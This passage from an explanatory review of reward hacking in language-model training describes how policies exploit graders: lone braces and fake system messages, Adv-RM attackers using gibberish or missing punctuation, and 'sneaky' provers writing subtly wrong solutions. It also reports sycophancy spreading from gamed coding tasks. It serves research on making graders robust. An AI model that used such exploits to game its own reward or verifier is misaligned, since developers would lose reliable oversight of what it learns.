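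A low average false-positive rate can also hide one serious weakness. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, on their 14 patterns. It rejected nearly all of them, and its average rate was only about 6%, but it accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the patterns, "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%. The researchers calculated that their policy would almost never earn a reward from Qwen3.8-27B with these patterns, so they didn't train against it.

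### Training a second policy to find the errors

Zhao and colleagues knew what kind of answer to add because a policy had already used it to exploit a grader. In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia and Georgia Tech automated the search for exploits with a method called Adv-RM. It trains an attacking policy solely to write answers that a reward model overrates.

The attack needs two reward models, the target and a second one for comparison. Both have their scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker earns

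reward = r₁ − λ · r₂  if r₁ is above a threshold

reward = r₁ − C  otherwise

where r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's. The threshold is the average score that the target gives the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. The table shows the rewards for some invented scores, with λ at 10, C at 25 and the threshold at 0.

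| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Excellent | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18.0 |
| Bad, but fools the target | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Bad, but fools both | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18.0 |
| Bad, and fools neither | −2.0 | −2.0 | −27.0 |

The large λ matters because two reward models can both score an answer highly and still give it different scores. With λ at 1, scores of 5 and 3 would give the attacker a reward of 2 for what may be an excellent answer. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

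The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and collected the answers it wrote along the way. They kept an answer only if the target scored it above the threshold and the gap between the two models' scores was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for ordinary answers. Each answer they kept became the rejected half of a preference pair, and the chosen half was an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target had scored above average. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it in the same way.

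The test on strong graders used the three leading reward models mentioned earlier. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred the attacker's answer to another answer, but human judges preferred the other one. The baseline was a policy trained in the normal way on the same reward model, but for three times as long as was best for quality.

| Target | Success of the attacker | Success of the overtrained policy | What fooled the target |
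|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Leaving out punctuation |

Each figure is based on about 50 answers. The overtrained policies did much less damage than the attackers, and Bukharin and colleagues note that their answers were often good apart from minor quirks such as too much formatting. A deliberate search therefore finds errors that normal training may reach much later or never.

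Language models were less reliable than people at recognising successful attacks. Llama 405B counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successful, compared with 83% for the human judges. The reward model is also built on Llama, so the two may share some errors. A developer who used Llama 405B to check the results would have thought the reward model much safer than it was.

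### Why disagreement identifies only the strange answers

Adv-RM treats disagreement between graders as a sign that an answer is bad. In the ensemble experiments, disagreement was strongly related to quality for the attacker's answers but hardly at all for ordinary ones.

This is probably because disagreement has different causes in the two cases. On ordinary answers, the two reward models differ slightly by chance, for example because of the order of their training examples, and this is as likely to separate their scores on a good answer as on a bad one. On a strange answer, a very large gap means that at least one model is badly wrong. The attacker's answers all score high with the target and low with the second model. Answers this unusual are mostly bad, so the target is usually the one in error.

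For the same reason, Adv-RM can't find errors that the two models share. In the table of invented scores, a bad answer that both models score highly gets the attacker the same reward as an excellent answer. A shared preference for long answers or lists therefore remains after the retraining. Adv-RM is most useful against gibberish and missing punctuation, where graders differ. In the experiments, attacks on one of the Nemotron models didn't work on the other.

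### What retraining gained and cost

Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models of up to 340 billion parameters, but the ones they retrained and used as graders had 8 billion. In the test with human preference data, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps. With the retrained reward model, the policy stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary one. In a test with a gold reward model, retraining raised the policy's peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the decline afterwards.

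About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best. Adding more made the trained policy worse, probably because the attacker's answers resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so the researchers stopped.

Training an ordinary reward model took 32 GPU hours and training a policy on it took 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM trains an attacker policy and another reward model, which adds 224 more. Two rounds therefore bring the total to 672 GPU hours, three times the original amount.

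A method called RRM, which adds comparisons with randomly chosen answers to other prompts, needs less compute and was competitive in these tests, though training with it was less stable. The two methods can be combined. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that adversarially trained reward models produce better policies. A language model preferred these policies' answers on two benchmarks, and the policies drifted less from the starting policy. Strengthening the adversarial training from medium to high made no significant difference.

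In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used one policy to search for a reward model's errors and trained a separate model, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They left the reward model itself unchanged. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others, which suggests that different exploits produce similar patterns in the activations. Reward hacking itself also carried over between tasks. A policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

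### Karpathy's endless errors

In Patel's interview, Karpathy objected to retraining the judge on "dhdhdhdh" because there is "an infinity of adversarial examples". He thought they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of retraining, but he wasn't certain, because such a model may have a trillion parameters. He expected the laboratories were already trying this, but still thought the field needed other ideas.

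Some errors in the grader very probably always remain. The end of Adv-RM's second round doesn't show otherwise, because it shows only that one kind of attack had stopped working. That attack starts from one model and looks for disagreement with one other grader. The retrained reward model may also have learned to recognise the attacker's style without getting better at judging quality, in which case an attacker with a different style might succeed at once.

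But a grader with errors can still be useful in training. It only has to last for one run against a policy that isn't deliberately searching for those errors. In GRPO, a pattern generally becomes more common only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's answers overall. In one of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the grader accepted a fake system message 30% of the time and the starting policy's answers 26% of the time, and the policy never adopted the message. If retraining pushes each pattern's false-positive rate below the acceptance rate for honest attempts, any number of errors can remain without spreading.

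This protection disappears on prompts that the policy can't yet solve, where honest attempts get almost no reward. Repairs also have to cover many patterns at once. When Lyu and colleagues blocked only the pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy exploited a different one, starting just 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in another.

The useful questions are how long a retrained grader resists exploitation and whether each round of retraining extends that time. The most direct measurements come from OpenAI.

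### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy (the "prover") and a grader (the "verifier") in turn over several rounds. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the task was school mathematics. The verifier scored each solution without seeing the correct answer, but the researchers used that answer to train both models.

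Each round has two phases. In the first, a fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. In the second, the prover learns to play two roles, helpful and sneaky, with a randomly chosen role given in its prompt. In both roles it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions then go into the next verifier's training data, labelled as wrong.

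The main version of the reward compares each solution's score with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its margin over the average if it suits the role, and the negative of that margin if it doesn't. For example, an incorrect solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one.

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. Its early solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated wrongly into an equation.

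To test whether the verifiers were robust to opponents other than this one, the researchers trained new policies to attack them, using three different rewards. One reward was the verifier's score alone, as in ordinary training with a grader. Each attack could run for up to 8,000 steps.

- Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained exploitable until the fourth round.
- Verifiers with a hundredth of its compute withstood all three attacks from the first round of retraining onwards.

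This is the best evidence against Karpathy's estimate that such training can't last for 100 or 1,000 steps, and it shows that a grader can resist exploitation by a policy much larger than itself. The 8,000 steps are close to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400, although the size of a step may differ. However, Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

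A verifier with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Poor settings may have caused this, but the researchers also suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. If so, this is a concern for developers who use the same network as policy and grader, as DeepSeek does.

The choice of reward also mattered. In one variant, a solution that didn't suit its role earned a fixed penalty whatever the verifier's score, and the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from the first round to the third before rising again. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Any method that adds artificial bad answers to a grader's training data runs a similar risk, including Adv-RM and Master-RM,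 which both take their bad answers from a different source than their good ones.

The researchers originally wanted to make solutions easier for people to check. A policy trained only to get correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew so long and strange that contractors with 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable but were somewhat less accurate. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

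### Collecting fresh labels from the policy's own answers

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a version without roles, which is closer to what a developer would do. They trained the policy on the verifier's score alone until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from every stage of that run, including stages when the policy was exploiting the verifier. They added these answers to the training data and started again with a new verifier.

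The policy generally took longer to break the verifier in later rounds, although one size of verifier got somewhat worse during retraining. Mid-sized verifiers, with about 0.3% to 1% of the policy's compute, benefited most. The retrained verifiers were only sometimes more robust against the other two kinds of attack. Retraining on one policy's exploits therefore protects well against similar policies but inconsistently against different ones, which fits Karpathy's objection fairly well.

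Answers from the trained policy have an advantage over artificial ones because they contain the errors that training actually produces. They still need correct labels, which a program can provide in school mathematics by checking the final answer. But a developer with such a program can use it as the reward and has little need for a language model as grader. The practical value of these experiments therefore depends on whether a verifier trained on problems with known answers stays robust on other tasks, which Kirchner and colleagues didn't test.

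For essays or medical advice, people would have to supply the labels. This may be practical if a grader needs only about as many labels as Adv-RM used. At ten minutes per answer, ten people could label 1,000 answers in a little over two working days, whereas marking every answer in a long training run would take decades. But they would need to recognise subtle faults as well as gibberish.

### Updating the grader at every step

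Between two rounds of retraining, the grader stays fixed and the policy can exploit it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed this interval by updating the reward model at every training step, right after the policy. The task was mathematics, and the reward model's input included a reference answer.

Cooper updates the reward model using pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. The correct solution is one that the policy generated and a rule-based program accepted. Such programs rarely accept wrong answers, and in a preliminary test, 96% of the answers one program accepted were correct. To produce the incorrect solution, another language model rewrites the correct one so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that this answer doesn't match the reference. The reward model then learns to score the correct solution above the incorrect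 one.

Hong and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The gain is small, and the design keeps the policy's own exploits out of the reward model's training data, because the incorrect solutions are always corrupted versions of correct ones. If a policy began to answer with a lone brace, Cooper would never show the reward model a brace marked as wrong. If every answer to a problem were a brace, the program would accept none of them. Cooper would then skip the update for that problem, so the reward model would get the least correction on the problems where the policy exploited it most.

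### Training the grader and the policy together

Several projects from 2026 train the grader on what the current policy writes. One motive is that a fixed grader makes more errors as the policy improves, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found with a frozen verifier. When the verifier and the policy trained together, the verifier's error rate fell, and the policy did better on all five benchmarks.

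Using current examples also seems to help. In *V₁* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned both to write programs and to compare them. It did better on every benchmark when it practised comparing programs it had just written than when it practised on programs the original model had written before training began. But the researchers used the comparisons to choose among finished answers, so the result doesn't show how well such a grader would resist exploitation.

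*STRIDE* (2026) describes a critical instability in an earlier method that trained a policy together with a verifier of its individual reasoning steps. The verifier's rewards for single steps were hard to reconcile with whether the final answer was right, which made the policy updates unreliable.

Unlike that earlier method, *CoVerRL* (2026) trains without the correct final answers. One model writes several solutions to each problem, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The model also learns to act as a verifier that filters out answers that are common but wrong. Better filtering should give more accurate labels, which should improve the model at both solving and verifying. But the same process can also reinforce errors. If six of eight solutions contain the same mistake and the verifier misses it, the model learns from the resulting wrong answer in both roles.

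With rubrics, a developer can change the grading criteria instead of retraining the grader. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy. It scores every answer against several rubrics for the same prompt and uses the average as the reward, so a gap in one rubric has less effect.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before the policy's training starts. A language model writes answers that satisfy the current rubric but fail at the task. Once an independent check confirms that an answer is defective, the method revises the rubric to catch the defect and verifies that the answer now scores lower. The next attack targets the revised rubric. This addresses the omissions that let the medical policies of Mahmoud and colleagues score well with bloated answers. It does less about a verifier that misreads a sound criterion, since revising the rubric doesn't make the model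 that applies it more accurate.
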